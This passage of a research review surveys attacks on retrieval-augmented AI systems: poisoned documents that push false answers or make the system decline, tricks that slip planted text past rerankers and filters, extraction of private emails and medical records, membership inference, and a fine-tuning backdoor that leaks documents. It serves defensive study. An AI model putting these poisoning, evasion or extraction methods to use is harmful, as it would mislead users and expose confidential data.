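Companies also use such models as filters in finished products, to screen users' questions or the answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless Wikipedia documents would affect five of these filters, including Llama Guard 2. Each filter judged 6,795 harmful questions alone and then with five retrieved documents attached. The filters changed their verdict on 10.9% of questions on average, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. When the filters judged answers instead, they changed 8.4% of verdicts. People who checked 150 of these changes found that 64% were for the worse.

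A single document was enough to cause most of the changes. On harmless questions, the documents corrected false alarms more often than they caused new errors, which suggests that encyclopedia text pushes the filters towards calling everything safe. Telling the filters to ignore the documents usually reduced the number of changes, but for four of the five filters screening questions, a larger share of the remaining changes were mistakes. These findings do not directly undermine An and colleagues' measurements, because their judge never saw the documents.

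How much this matters for a product depends on where its refusals come from. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on 7,664 prompts sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 without retrieval. A separate filter stopped 794 of them before they reached the model, and the model refused another 790. Two other models in the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, had no such input blocks. An experiment on Opus 5 alone, without the filter, would therefore miss about half of the refusals. Retrieved passages don't affect a filter that reads only the user's question, but a single harmless paragraph may change the result if the filter reads the passages too.

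## Experiments with poisoned documents

Researchers who study poisoning plant text in a system's corpus, which nobody had done in the experiments with harmful questions. They then ask the system innocent questions and count how often it gives the answer an attacker wanted. In the best-known experiment, the researchers added five short texts per question to a corpus of almost 2.7 million, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the chosen questions. Later studies found attacks that need only one text, but also found that attacks succeed far less often when the corpus holds several good answers to the same question. The published defences are hard to judge because many of the tests contain clues that a real attacker could leave out.

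### What a planted text has to do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the usual account of these attacks. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer (for example, that Tim Cook runs OpenAI), then adds texts to the corpus to make the system give that answer. The attacker cannot read the rest of the corpus or query the language model. In the harder version, the attacker also knows nothing about the retriever.

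A planted text P has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that P is among the k passages the retriever selects for the question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer, a*, when P is the only passage it reads. In the notation used earlier for the context, these are:

P ∈ D_k and G(i + P + q) = a*

In practice, P will usually appear in the context alongside other passages. Zou and colleagues reason that a text that misleads the model on its own is also more likely to mislead it when other passages are present.

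The two conditions can conflict, since a text that closely resembles the question may say nothing false, and a persuasive falsehood may rank too low to reach the model. The team tested each condition separately on Natural Questions. Texts that only repeated the question took every place in the context, but the system gave the false answer only 3% of the time. Texts that only stated the falsehood took about half the places and produced the false answer 69% of the time. Texts that did both succeeded 97% of the time. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, texts that only stated the falsehood succeeded every time. Ordinary misinformation on the right subject can evidently mislead the system even if nobody has tried to get it retrieved.

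For the main experiment, the researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three datasets. GPT-4 supplied a false answer to each question, which the researchers checked by hand. They planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five passages by embedding search and passed them to Google's PaLM 2. Without an attack, the system answered 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly. With the planted texts among 2,681,468 clean ones, 97% of the questions received the attacker's answer. This attack success rate was 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages.

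The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the response. This can overcount successes. For example, one response said the false answer was true "in an alternate universe" and then corrected it. When people judged the responses instead, the success rate on Natural Questions was 98% for PaLM 2 and 92% for GPT-4, compared with 97% for GPT-4 on the automatic count.

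### Why so few texts are enough

Five texts are about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions corpus:

5 / 2,681,473 ≈ 0.0000019

This share is a poor measure of the danger. As in the adoption-leave example, a planted text only has to outscore the few passages closest to the question, and five that do so will fill the context. Most of the other 2.68 million passages are about something else and would not have reached the context, so adding millions more like them would not protect the system. Zou and colleagues confirmed this with a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, where the attack still succeeded on 95% of the same questions.

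In the main experiment, planted texts made up 96% of the retrieved passages, or 4.8 out of five on average. The attack can also succeed with fewer. When the researchers fixed the number of planted texts in the context, its success rate on Natural Questions was 48% with one, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. Retrieving more passages weakens the attack but does not stop it. With 50 passages in the context, five of them planted, the attack succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

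The closeness to one question that gets a planted text retrieved also makes it useless for most others. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that they had not targeted. The system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. The number of texts an attacker needs therefore grows in proportion to the number of questions:

texts needed = texts per question × questions targeted

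At five poisoned texts per question, an attacker needs 500 texts to target 100 questions and 50,000 to target 10,000, and those 50,000 would be about 1.8% of the enlarged corpus. Each text took fewer than three GPT-4 queries to write on average, and finding places to put the texts is harder than writing them. An attacker needs very few to spread one false claim about a competitor, but a great many to make an encyclopedia assistant generally unreliable.

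This calculation would change if the same texts worked for many questions. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), describes UniC-RAG, a method that optimises a small shared set of texts for a range of questions. The method requires access to the retriever's parameters, and its success depends on how closely the attacker's sample of questions matches what users ask.

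### One text per question

An attacker may not be able to place even five texts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones in the context, so it takes more effort and is easier to notice. Their attack, CorruptRAG, uses a single text per question. They report that it succeeded more often on three datasets than four earlier attacks did, and that it got past four defences. The attacker must know the correct answer as well as the question, but can usually get the answer by asking the system beforehand.

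Their criticism of PoisonedRAG is too strong, because one planted text among four clean ones still succeeded 48% of the time in the earlier study. The clean passages often do little to counter the planted one. When Zhang and colleagues examined ordinary searches for 50 Natural Questions items, most returned fewer than three relevant passages out of five.

A one-text attack is nonetheless a more realistic threat, since it might take only a single edit to a wiki or a single email. Many of the figures that other papers give for CorruptRAG do not measure this, however. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a team with five members in common with the first, recorded success rates of 88% and 89% for its two versions on Natural Questions. They also report an F1-score, which combines the share of places taken by planted texts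 (precision) with the share of planted texts that the system retrieved (recall). One text in a context of five could score at most:

F1 = 2 × (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 + 1) ≈ 0.33

The reported scores are 0.86 and 0.95, so the benchmark must have used several texts per question.

### Documents that block answers

A planted document can also attack availability by making the system decline to answer. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov introduced such "blocker" documents in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues included three versions in their benchmark. On Natural Questions, the system declined to answer 59% to 87% of the targeted questions, nearly all of which it had answered correctly before. On MS-MARCO, the range was 35% to 68%. Users may well mistake "I don't know" for ordinary caution, so this attack could go unreported for longer than a false answer.

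Blocking was easier to stop than false answers. Two defences that instruct the model to use its own knowledge as well as the passages reduced the success rate of the most effective blocker on Natural Questions from 87% to 1% or less. This works for facts the model learned in training, but it would not help the employee who asks about adoption leave, because the company's policy was not in the training data.

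Other attacks try to block every question that contains a chosen word, such as a company's name. The attacker does not have to predict the questions, but does need access to the retriever's parameters. The benchmark tested three of these attacks on Natural Questions, with success rates of 99%, 35% and 0% when the system compared embeddings by cosine similarity. An engineer might choose a similarity measure without considering security, but switching to the plain dot product raised the success rates of the two weaker attacks to 81% and 97%. The dot product also gives higher scores to longer embeddings, which probably gives an attacker another way to get a poisoned document retrieved.

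### Corpora with more correct answers

The benchmark's most reassuring result comes from expanding the corpora. Zhang and colleagues compared 13 attacks and seven defences on five standard datasets, then made two expanded versions of each. For every targeted question, they used GPT-4o-mini to write new passages supporting the correct answer, five for the medium version and 30 for the large one. They put the question at the start of each new passage so that the passage would rank highly.

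The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions.

| Attack | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Planted instructions, retriever known | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG, basic version | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, refined version | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Most successful blocker document | 87% | 5% | 4% |

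The medium expanded corpus has only 500 more passages than the original (0.02%), and the large one has 3,000 more. In the earlier study, some 18 million additional Wikipedia passages made almost no difference to PoisonedRAG. These 500 made a large difference because they competed with its planted texts for the same five places. The planted texts filled roughly 96% of the places with the original corpus, 48% with the medium expansion and 19% with the large one.

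How far this carries over to real products depends on the question. An attacker targeting a well-known fact has to outrank or outweigh many independent pages that state it, but a company's leave policy may appear in only one document, and a new or obscure subject may have hardly any good pages. The expansions probably also overstate the protection that ordinary text gives, because they begin with the exact question a user will ask. Few real documents do, and that advantage usually belongs to the attacker. An operator could create similar passages by writing a page of frequently asked questions, but would have to guess which questions somebody might target.

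The refined version of CorruptRAG is a reason for caution because it still succeeded on 20% of Natural Questions items and 44% of MS-MARCO items after the large expansion.

PoisonedRAG's success rate on the original Natural Questions corpus was also much lower in the benchmark (62%) than in the first study (97%). PaLM 2 was no longer available, so Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to write the planted texts and to answer the questions. When GPT-4.1 wrote the texts instead, success rose to 84%, closing much of the gap. Using a better model to answer the questions may make the attack less successful. Of the ten models the team compared, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was markedly more resistant than the rest, especially to false answers, though none was immune. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the models in current products would perform.

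### How far reranking protects

Most of these experiments left out the reranker that many products use. A reranker might not help, because a planted text is relevant to the question. Zou and colleagues tested two designs that assess the relevance of retrieved text, and the attack still succeeded on 77% and 78% of Natural Questions items.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found a larger benefit. Their retriever fetched 100 candidates, and a reranker chose five of them. They tested two small rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA, after further training on 1,000 questions and ordinary documents, but no poisoned ones. The table gives attack success rates on 500 Natural Questions questions, with five planted texts per question and Llama-3-8B writing the answers.

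| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| CorruptRAG, basic version | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG, refined version | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| Planted instructions | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Plain false statements | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| New attack, reranker unknown | 91.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| New attack, reranker known | 82.2% | 72.2% | 71.0% |

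The reranker blocked the basic version of CorruptRAG almost completely, and accuracy returned nearly to its level without an attack. But the older attacks were not designed to score well with a reranker. Yang and colleagues designed the attack in the last two rows to do so, and it recovered most of the success rate lost to the reranker, even when the attacker had no access to the reranker. With access, a single planted text achieved a success rate of 58.6% on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS-MARCO.

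Before reranking, the system appended the user's question to every candidate, clean or planted, which cancels the advantage of a planted text that already contains the question. Any deployer could do the same, since the system always has the user's question, but it is not a standard part of reranking. The table therefore shows the combined effect of appending the question and reranking, and a deployer who only adds a reranker may get less protection than these figures suggest. Plain false statements, which do not rely on containing the question, lost much less of their success than the other older attacks.

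### Filters and their side effects

Filters are meant to remove planted passages before the model processes them. An early approach looked for unnatural text by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the words low probability. This can catch strings of odd characters, but most planted texts now come from language models and read fluently. In the benchmark, a perplexity filter reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions only from 62% to 60%.

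TrustRAG, another defence in the benchmark, did much better, cutting PoisonedRAG's success rate to 5%. It groups the retrieved passages by similarity, removes suspicious groups, and then has the model answer from what is left and its own knowledge. But Zhang and colleagues found that TrustRAG often removed every retrieved passage, even when all of them were clean, and that its accuracy was usually more than 20 percentage points below that of an ordinary system that was not under attack. With the medium expansion of Natural Questions, the undefended system was 97% accurate under one blocker attack, compared with 76% for the system with TrustRAG.

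Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combined three checks. One computes new embeddings with a different model and keeps the largest group of passages. Another removes passages whose opening closely repeats the question. The third, which is much slower, uses a language model to check whether a passage contradicts the model's prior knowledge. In the default setup, which uses the two fast checks, the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO.

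The filter was weaker against an attacker who knew of it and reworded the repeated question. Such an attack succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions items. Turning on the slow check lowered this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The slow check can also work against the purpose of retrieval, which is to give the model facts it lacks or has wrong. Munir and colleagues try to allow for this by keeping a passage if the model is unsure or if there is evidence of a genuine update.

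Other defences limit how much any single passage can influence the answer, and some are backed by mathematical proofs. In Yang and colleagues' tests, one of these, RobustRAG, lowered the success rate of their strongest attack only from 72.2% to 69.2%, while TrustRAG lowered it to 48.0%. Answering 100 questions took 3.4 minutes without a defence, 16.8 with TrustRAG and 25.3 with RobustRAG.

### Clues in the tests

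A filter can do well on a test because the planted texts share a feature unrelated to their falsehood. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, looked for such shortcuts in 21 published evaluations of poisoning defences. Eight verifiably used planted texts that contained the targeted question word for word, as those produced by PoisonedRAG's published code do. Five more used texts that stood out for their length or repetition. Two used texts with neither kind of feature, and the other six could not be classified from the published material.

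RAGuard filters passages by examining how predictable each one is and how similar it is to the question. A reimplementation of it missed 19.1% of PoisonedRAG's planted passages. When the repeated question was deleted from those passages and nothing else was changed, it missed 76.3%.

Leaving the question out of a poisoned text makes the text less likely to be retrieved, but it is unclear by how much. In Kumar and Sahaym's test, the system still retrieved 93% of the shortened texts for their targeted questions. Zou and colleagues had earlier found that only about half of such texts reached the top five results on Natural Questions. The results may differ because the two teams set up their searches differently.

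Their other criticism concerns the threshold, the score above which a filter removes a passage. Researchers often summarise a filter's performance by its AUROC, which is the chance that a random planted passage gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. But a filter in a product has to either keep or remove each passage, and a good ranking does not guarantee that it removes the right ones. Suppose clean passages score below 0.1, planted ones score 0.9, and the operator sets the threshold at 0.5. If an attacker rewrites the planted passages so that they score 0.3, they still rank above every clean passage and the AUROC is still 1, but the filter removes none of them.

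Kumar and Sahaym tested a filter they had trained themselves by padding planted medical texts with shuffled words until they were as long as the clean ones. The filter's AUROC was still 0.953, but at its working threshold the share of planted texts it missed rose from 0% to 98.6%. A threshold that wrongly removed 5% of clean passages would have reduced that share to 32.1%. The same padding raised the share missed by TrustRAG's first stage from 0% to 82.7%.

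They acknowledge that they tested the link between these clues and filter performance on only four collections of documents. For individual combinations of collection, attack and defence, the link ran in the opposite direction from the one expected in 40 of 90 cases. An attacker who knew how their filter worked got 97.7% of planted documents past it. Their evidence casts doubt on many reported detection rates, but it does not establish what the rates would be against realistic poisoned documents.

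### False alarms when poison is rare

Of the 21 evaluations, 12 did not report how often the filter removed clean passages at the threshold in use. This rate matters a great deal when almost everything in the corpus is genuine. The share of removed passages that are really planted is:

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of screened passages that are planted, t is the share of planted passages the filter catches, and f is the share of clean passages it removes.

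Imagine a service that answers 10,000 questions a day from five passages each, and suppose that one retrieved passage in 1,000 is planted. That makes 50 planted passages and 49,950 clean ones. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, RAGuard wrongly removed 9.8% of clean passages on average, and it caught 80.9% of PoisonedRAG's original texts. Combining these two figures as an illustration gives:

precision = (0.001 × 0.809) / (0.001 × 0.809 + 0.999 × 0.098) ≈ 0.008

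Each day the filter would remove about 40 planted passages and 4,895 clean ones, or roughly 120 clean passages for every planted one. If the attacker left out the repeated question, the filter would remove about 12 planted passages and still remove 4,895 clean ones.

Nobody could review that many removals by hand, so they would have to be automatic. If the filter's mistakes were independent, about 40% of questions would lose at least one clean passage (1 − 0.902⁵ ≈ 0.40). The loss does little harm when the other four passages contain the same information, but if the lost passage was the current leave policy, the employee gets a wrong answer or none, even without an attack.

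A filter with fewer false alarms can still miss poisoned texts. The perplexity filter in the same study wrongly removed only 0.3% of clean passages on average, but it missed all of PoisonedRAG's texts on Natural Questions. Screening the whole corpus in advance is harder still, because planted passages make up an even smaller share of it. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of the Natural Questions corpus would flag about 26,800 clean passages to find at most five planted ones for a single targeted question.

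### What the designs assume

These experiments begin with the planted text already in the corpus. Zou and colleagues argue that this is realistic, citing a conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Researchers have also found planted web content outside the laboratory. But the experiments don't test how hard it is to add the text, which varies greatly between workplace, legal and web products.

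In these experiments, the attacker also knows the question, though not necessarily its exact wording. PoisonedRAG still succeeded 87% of the time on Natural Questions when a model reworded the questions before the search. Conversation is a bigger obstacle. When Zhang and colleagues spread a question over several turns of a chat, attacks became less effective, probably because the system rewrote the last turn into a new query that matched the planted texts less well. PoisonedRAG also did worse against an agent that ran its own searches, with success rates between 52% and 72% on the three datasets.

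Nearly all the targeted questions have a short factual answer, which makes successful attacks easy to count. Many questions that somebody would pay to influence, such as which product to buy, have no single right answer, so these results are of little help in judging how easily a planted text could bias a recommendation.

Finally, the corpora do not change after the attack. The largest test of PoisonedRAG used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, in which no editor could revert a false claim and no new page could contradict it. In a live corpus, somebody might correct the planted text before any user asks the question. A fixed corpus also limits the attacker, who in PoisonedRAG writes the texts once and never sees the result. On a public web answer service, an attacker can ask the targeted question, read the answer and revise the planted page until it works.

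## Experiments on the leakage of private documents

An attacker may be able to read private files through an assistant just by asking questions, without planting anything in the corpus. In the best-known experiment, from 2024, between 18% and 73% of an attacker's questions made the model copy out private emails or medical conversations, depending on the model and the corpus. Later studies found defences that reduce this copying, but none that stops every attack. The strongest way to keep a document from a particular user is to leave it out of the model's context, but researchers have seldom tested this.

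### What can leak, and to whom

The company in the adoption-leave example has a board paper in its corpus that proposes cutting the leave. Ana, a director, is allowed to read the paper, but Ben, an employee, is not.

Verbatim extraction occurs when the assistant copies sentences from the board paper into an answer to Ben. Ben learns less from membership inference. Suppose an anonymous sender has given him what looks like the board paper. If the assistant's replies show that the same text is in the company's files, he learns that the paper is genuine, although he has read nothing new. Unauthorised retrieval happens earlier, when the retriever puts the board paper into the context for Ben's question. This is a permission failure even if the answer never mentions the paper.

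These outcomes can occur separately. A clinic's chatbot might be authorised to retrieve past patients' conversations to answer anyone's question, but repeating one patient's words to a stranger would be a breach. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such material protected knowledge, which the system may use to support an answer but must not reveal beyond what a policy allows. Most extraction experiments resemble the clinic example, whereas Copilot retrieves only files that the user is already allowed to open.

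### Copying text out of the corpus

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, built question-answering systems on two corpora. One held 500,000 emails from employees of Enron, the failed US energy company, and the other held 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors from the website HealthCareMagic. The retriever gave the model two documents per question. The attacker could only send questions and read the answers.

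The team asked 250 general questions to extract as much text as possible, and 250 targeted ones to extract phone numbers and other personal details from the emails, or cases of a particular disease from the conversations. They counted a question as successful if the answer copied at least 20 tokens (roughly 15 words) from the corpus.

| Corpus | Model | Successful general questions | Successful targeted questions | Targeted items obtained |
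|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama-2-7B | 107 | 118 | 89 |
| Medical | Llama-2-13B | 96 | 54 | 41 |
| Medical | GPT-3.5 | 115 | 183 | 148 |
| Emails | Llama-2-7B | 54 | 46 | 107 |
| Emails | Llama-2-13B | 95 | 117 | 256 |
| Emails | GPT-3.5 | 116 | 129 | 205 |

One answer can contain several personal details, which is why 250 questions could produce 256 of them.

With GPT-3.5, the general questions retrieved only 452 different emails, or 0.09% of the collection, and produced 122 distinct copied excerpts. At two documents per question, retrieving every email would take at least 250,000 questions, which an operator would almost certainly notice. An attacker who wants one person's phone number needs far fewer questions, so targeted extraction is the more realistic danger.

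Zeng and colleagues also tried some simple defences with Llama-2-7B. Reranking made almost no difference. Having another model first summarise the documents in its own words roughly halved the copying in response to general questions. But a summary keeps whatever the question asks about, and targeted questions extracted more personal details from the emails than they did without summaries.

### Newer models and defences

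Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are now mainly of historical interest. The best follow-up is *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026), which tested six attacks and four defences on the same two sources of private text, a Harry Potter collection and a Pokémon encyclopedia.

When an attacker openly asked for the retrieved text, the more capable models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, reproduced more of it than Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B did. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the OpenAI models' greater skill at following instructions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may behave differently. The result still suggests that making models more capable will not stop such leaks unless developers also train them to keep retrieved text confidential.

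Each defence had a gap:

- Screening questions for signs of extraction stopped most attacks, but missed one that used ordinary-sounding questions. That attack mostly obtained paraphrases. On a Chinese medical corpus, its answers had a word-overlap score of 0.2% with the retrieved text, compared with 61% for a cruder attack. A paraphrase can still reveal a diagnosis, however.
- Requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between question and passage almost ended extraction, but it also removed many passages that legitimate users needed.
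- Telling the model to summarise cut the cruder attack's overlap score from 100% to 4% on a Vietnamese medical corpus, but only from 61% to 36% on the Chinese one.
- Telling the model not to reveal private text worked against most attacks, but much less well against the one with ordinary-sounding questions.

A deployer would probably combine several of these defences, but the benchmark tested them one at a time. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, found no experiments on defences used in sequence. None of these defences addresses a model that somebody has tampered with. Tran and colleagues describe an attack that plants a hidden trigger during fine-tuning and then leaks chosen documents up to 94% of the time.

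### Retrieved text and training data

Retrieval can also protect privacy. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Zeng and colleagues tested whether retrieved documents make them less likely to repeat it. They used GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small model whose training data included the Enron emails. Without retrieval, it output 245 real email addresses in response to 5,000 prompts. With passages from either Wikipedia or the medical conversations, it output two. The team also gave the model the openings of 1,000 training texts. Its continuations closely matched the originals for 213 of them without retrieval, 70 with Wikipedia passages and 34 with medical ones.

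The benefit depends on what is in the corpus. When the team used a different collection of emails as the corpus, the model revealed only four addresses from its training data but 20 from the retrieved emails. The number of phone numbers it revealed rose from 27 without retrieval to 82 with it, 17 from the training data and 65 from the corpus.

Retrieval also protects memorised data less well in conversation. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, held ten-turn conversations with three older models that had no training as assistants, using Wikipedia text as the corpus. Retrieval reduced the disclosure of memorised contact details by 74% to 83% when the system kept no previous turns, but by only 26% to 38% when it kept the whole conversation, as most chat products do. Keeping even one previous turn removed most of the benefit.

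Much of the effect may have little to do with retrieval. When the system kept no record of earlier turns, random Wikipedia passages produced at least 91% of the reduction that relevant ones did. With the full conversation, they produced between 47% and 78%, though those results were noisy. Extra text of any sort seems to make a model less likely to reproduce what it has memorised. This is a welcome side effect for a deployer, but the documents in the corpus are usually more sensitive than anything in the model's training data.

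### Inferring that a document is present

It is hard to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. *Leak It* (2026) reports that a baseline that never used the model did at least as well as every method tested. A document in a retrieval corpus is much easier to detect, because the retriever adds its text to the model's prompt.

Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024), in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*, stored 8,000 documents from each of the two private sources and held back 2,000. Their attacker already had a document's text and used the system's yes-or-no answer to judge whether the corpus contained it. The retriever found over 95% of the stored documents, so the outcome depended mainly on how the model replied. The researchers then instructed the model not to answer such questions. The table shows how often the attacker judged a document to be in the corpus.

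| Corpus | Model | Stored documents | Absent documents | Stored, with instruction | Absent, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Flan-UL2 | 100% | 61% | 67% | 2% |
| Medical | Llama-3-8B | 95% | 20% | 9% | 0% |
| Medical | Mistral-7B | 42% | 10% | 11% | 1% |
| Emails | Flan-UL2 | 100% | 56% | 77% | 4% |
| Emails | Llama-3-8B | 78% | 30% | 42% | 4% |
| Emails | Mistral-7B | 61% | 17% | 52% | 6% |

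The instruction nearly stopped the attack on Llama with medical text. With Flan-UL2, an older Google model, it arguably helped the attacker. Suppose that 1% of the documents an attacker checks are really in the medical corpus. The formula used earlier for the precision of filters gives the chance that a positive result is right:

without the instruction: (0.01 × 1.00) / (0.01 × 1.00 + 0.99 × 0.61) ≈ 0.016

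with the instruction: (0.01 × 0.67) / (0.01 × 0.67 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.25

Flan-UL2 said yes less often, but each yes was about 15 times as likely to be true.

A model's word probabilities can also reveal a fact that its answers no longer state. Anderson and colleagues put both the instruction and the retrieved documents in the part of Llama's input reserved for the operator. An attacker who saw only the answers then identified at most 1% of stored documents. But for an attacker who could also see the probabilities the model assigned to its words, the AUROC on the emails rose from 0.83 with no defence to 0.92. Few products show users these probabilities, but some programming interfaces do.

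Later attacks make fewer mistakes. *BudgetLeak* (2025) compares six methods on the medical conversations, allowing each to wrongly flag only one in 1,000 documents that are not in the corpus. The best method identified 13.4% of stored documents, and the others between 0% and 6.5%. If 1% of the checked documents are in the corpus, a positive result from the best method would be right about 58% of the time. Rewording each question before the search reduced one older method almost to chance but barely affected the best one. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* proposes watching for questions that closely match a single document, which is typical of these attacks, but somebody looking for a particular contract might also ask such a question.

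Only someone who already has the text can do this. Yet *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) points out that the presence of a patient's record or a contract can itself be confidential. An employer who has a message that an employee wrote to a doctor could learn which clinic treated the employee.

### Why refusal training does not enforce permissions

Ana and Ben might both ask whether the company plans to change adoption leave. The question and the board paper are both harmless, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests has no reason to refuse. The right answer depends on who is asking and on the file's access list, and neither the question nor the paper contains that information.

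An operator could instruct the model that Ben must not learn what the board paper says. The model would then have to apply this rule correctly to every passage and every rewording of the question. In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) built a permission system from language models. It classified 85% of 389 invented queries correctly and got about 58 wrong. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) enforced permissions by acting on a model's internal activity. This reduced violations by up to 86.5%, so at least 13.5% remained.

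Removing the paper before generation does not depend on the model's judgement. In the notation used earlier, with i for the instructions and q for the question, the two answers are:

Ana: r = G(i + {A, B, C} + q)

Ben: r = G(i + {A, B, D} + q)

The board paper, C, does not appear in the second formula, so no wording of q can make the model copy it from the context. Ben would get the same answer if the paper did not exist, so he can't infer that it exists either. The filter has to run before the system picks the top three passages. If it removed C afterwards, Ben would receive two passages instead of three, and he might infer from a less detailed answer that something was missing.

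This guarantee covers only the document that the filter removes. It fails if the access list is wrong or out of date, if an email that Ben is allowed to read quotes the document, or if the company has trained the model on it. *Permit* (2026) adds that a model can combine permitted facts into a forbidden conclusion. For example, if Ben is allowed to read a budget that halves next year's spending on adoption leave, the assistant could infer what the filter was meant to hide.

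*Contextual Candour* (2026) argues that permissions on whole documents are no longer sufficient, because one file often mixes material of different sensitivity and labelling every part is impractical. It proposes that the model adjust how much detail it gives according to the user's authorisation. This could be useful for documents that a user may know about in outline, but it again relies on the model's judgement, so removal is clearly safer for anything the user must not learn at all.

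### How close the tests come to real products

Zeng and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues, and Qi and colleagues ran the main experiments on systems they built from public data, not on commercial products. Bodea and colleagues found very few tests on live systems. One exception is a 2024 study by Zhenting Qi and others, a separate team from the benchmark's, which showed that production systems were vulnerable too, according to *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024). Security researchers have also found flaws in commercial products that exposed private data.

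The basic systems that Zeng and colleagues and Anderson and colleagues attacked did not filter their output. A filter that blocked long copied passages would have stopped much of the verbatim extraction, though not paraphrases or one-word answers. The experiments also ran every question against the whole corpus. They therefore measure what a model does with a private passage once it has one, and provide little evidence of how often a workplace product would retrieve a passage that the user may not read. Bodea and colleagues note that researchers have paid much less attention to leaks to unauthorised colleagues than to leaks of personal details to users. They scored access control at 0.65 out of 1 for the attention it had received and 0.17 out of 1 for how thoroughly researchers had tested it.

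The amount of copied text is also a poor measure of harm. Twenty tokens from an Enron email could be a private phone number or a standard legal footer. *Mind the Hook* (2026) shows that scoring rules can inflate measured leakage by counting phrases such as "Enron Corporation" as secrets, or make a defence look better than it is by ignoring the placeholders the defence inserts.

Some of the passages are sensitive. In one HealthCareMagic message, a 16-year-old whose mother does not like taking them to doctors asks whether two growing bumps could be cancer. The message contains no name, so a filter for names and phone numbers would miss it, but a relative might well recognise the writer.

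## Proofs of robustness and their assumptions

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one, as several did when researchers reworded or padded the planted texts. A few defences come with a mathematical proof that also covers unknown attacks. The best known is RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) presented in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. When one passage in ten is malicious, RobustRAG is guaranteed to answer about 70% of multiple-choice test questions and between 26% and 38% of open-ended questions correctly, whatever that passage contains. The guarantee no longer holds once the planted passages equal or outnumber the useful genuine ones, as they did in the main PoisonedRAG experiment.

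### What a certificate promises

A certificate of robustness says that if an attacker controls at most m of the k retrieved passages, the quality of the answer cannot fall below a stated level. Xiang and colleagues define this as:

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every r′ in R′

Here a is the right answer, and M scores a response against it (1 or 0 for a question with a short answer). R′ is the set of all responses the system could give with up to m corrupted passages, and τ is the guaranteed score. If τ is 1 for 71 of 100 test questions, the certified accuracy is 71%. The attacker may know the question, the defence and the model's parameters, and may write anything in the m passages.

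Nobody could test every possible text, so the system has to limit each passage's influence until R′ is small enough to check. Calculating τ also requires clean passages and the correct answer. A certificate can therefore measure a system's robustness on test questions, but it cannot be issued with an answer to a live user, because nobody knows then which passages are clean.

### Answering from each passage separately

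Instead of putting all the passages in one context, RobustRAG calls the model once for each passage p_j:

r_j = G(i + p_j + q), for j = 1, …, k

The model may reply that it doesn't know. A malicious passage can fully control the answer generated from it but doesn't affect the answers from other passages. For multiple-choice questions, the system then counts the answers as votes.

Suppose that seven of ten passages support answer A, one supports B and two give no answer. An attacker who replaces two of A's passages with ones supporting B changes the count from 7–1 to 5–3, and A still wins. Replacing three makes it 4–4, and the guarantee is lost. Each replacement can cut the lead by two votes, so A is safe if:

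n_A − n_B > 2m

where n_A and n_B are the votes from the clean passages. The lead here is 6, which exceeds 2m when m is 2 but not when m is 3.

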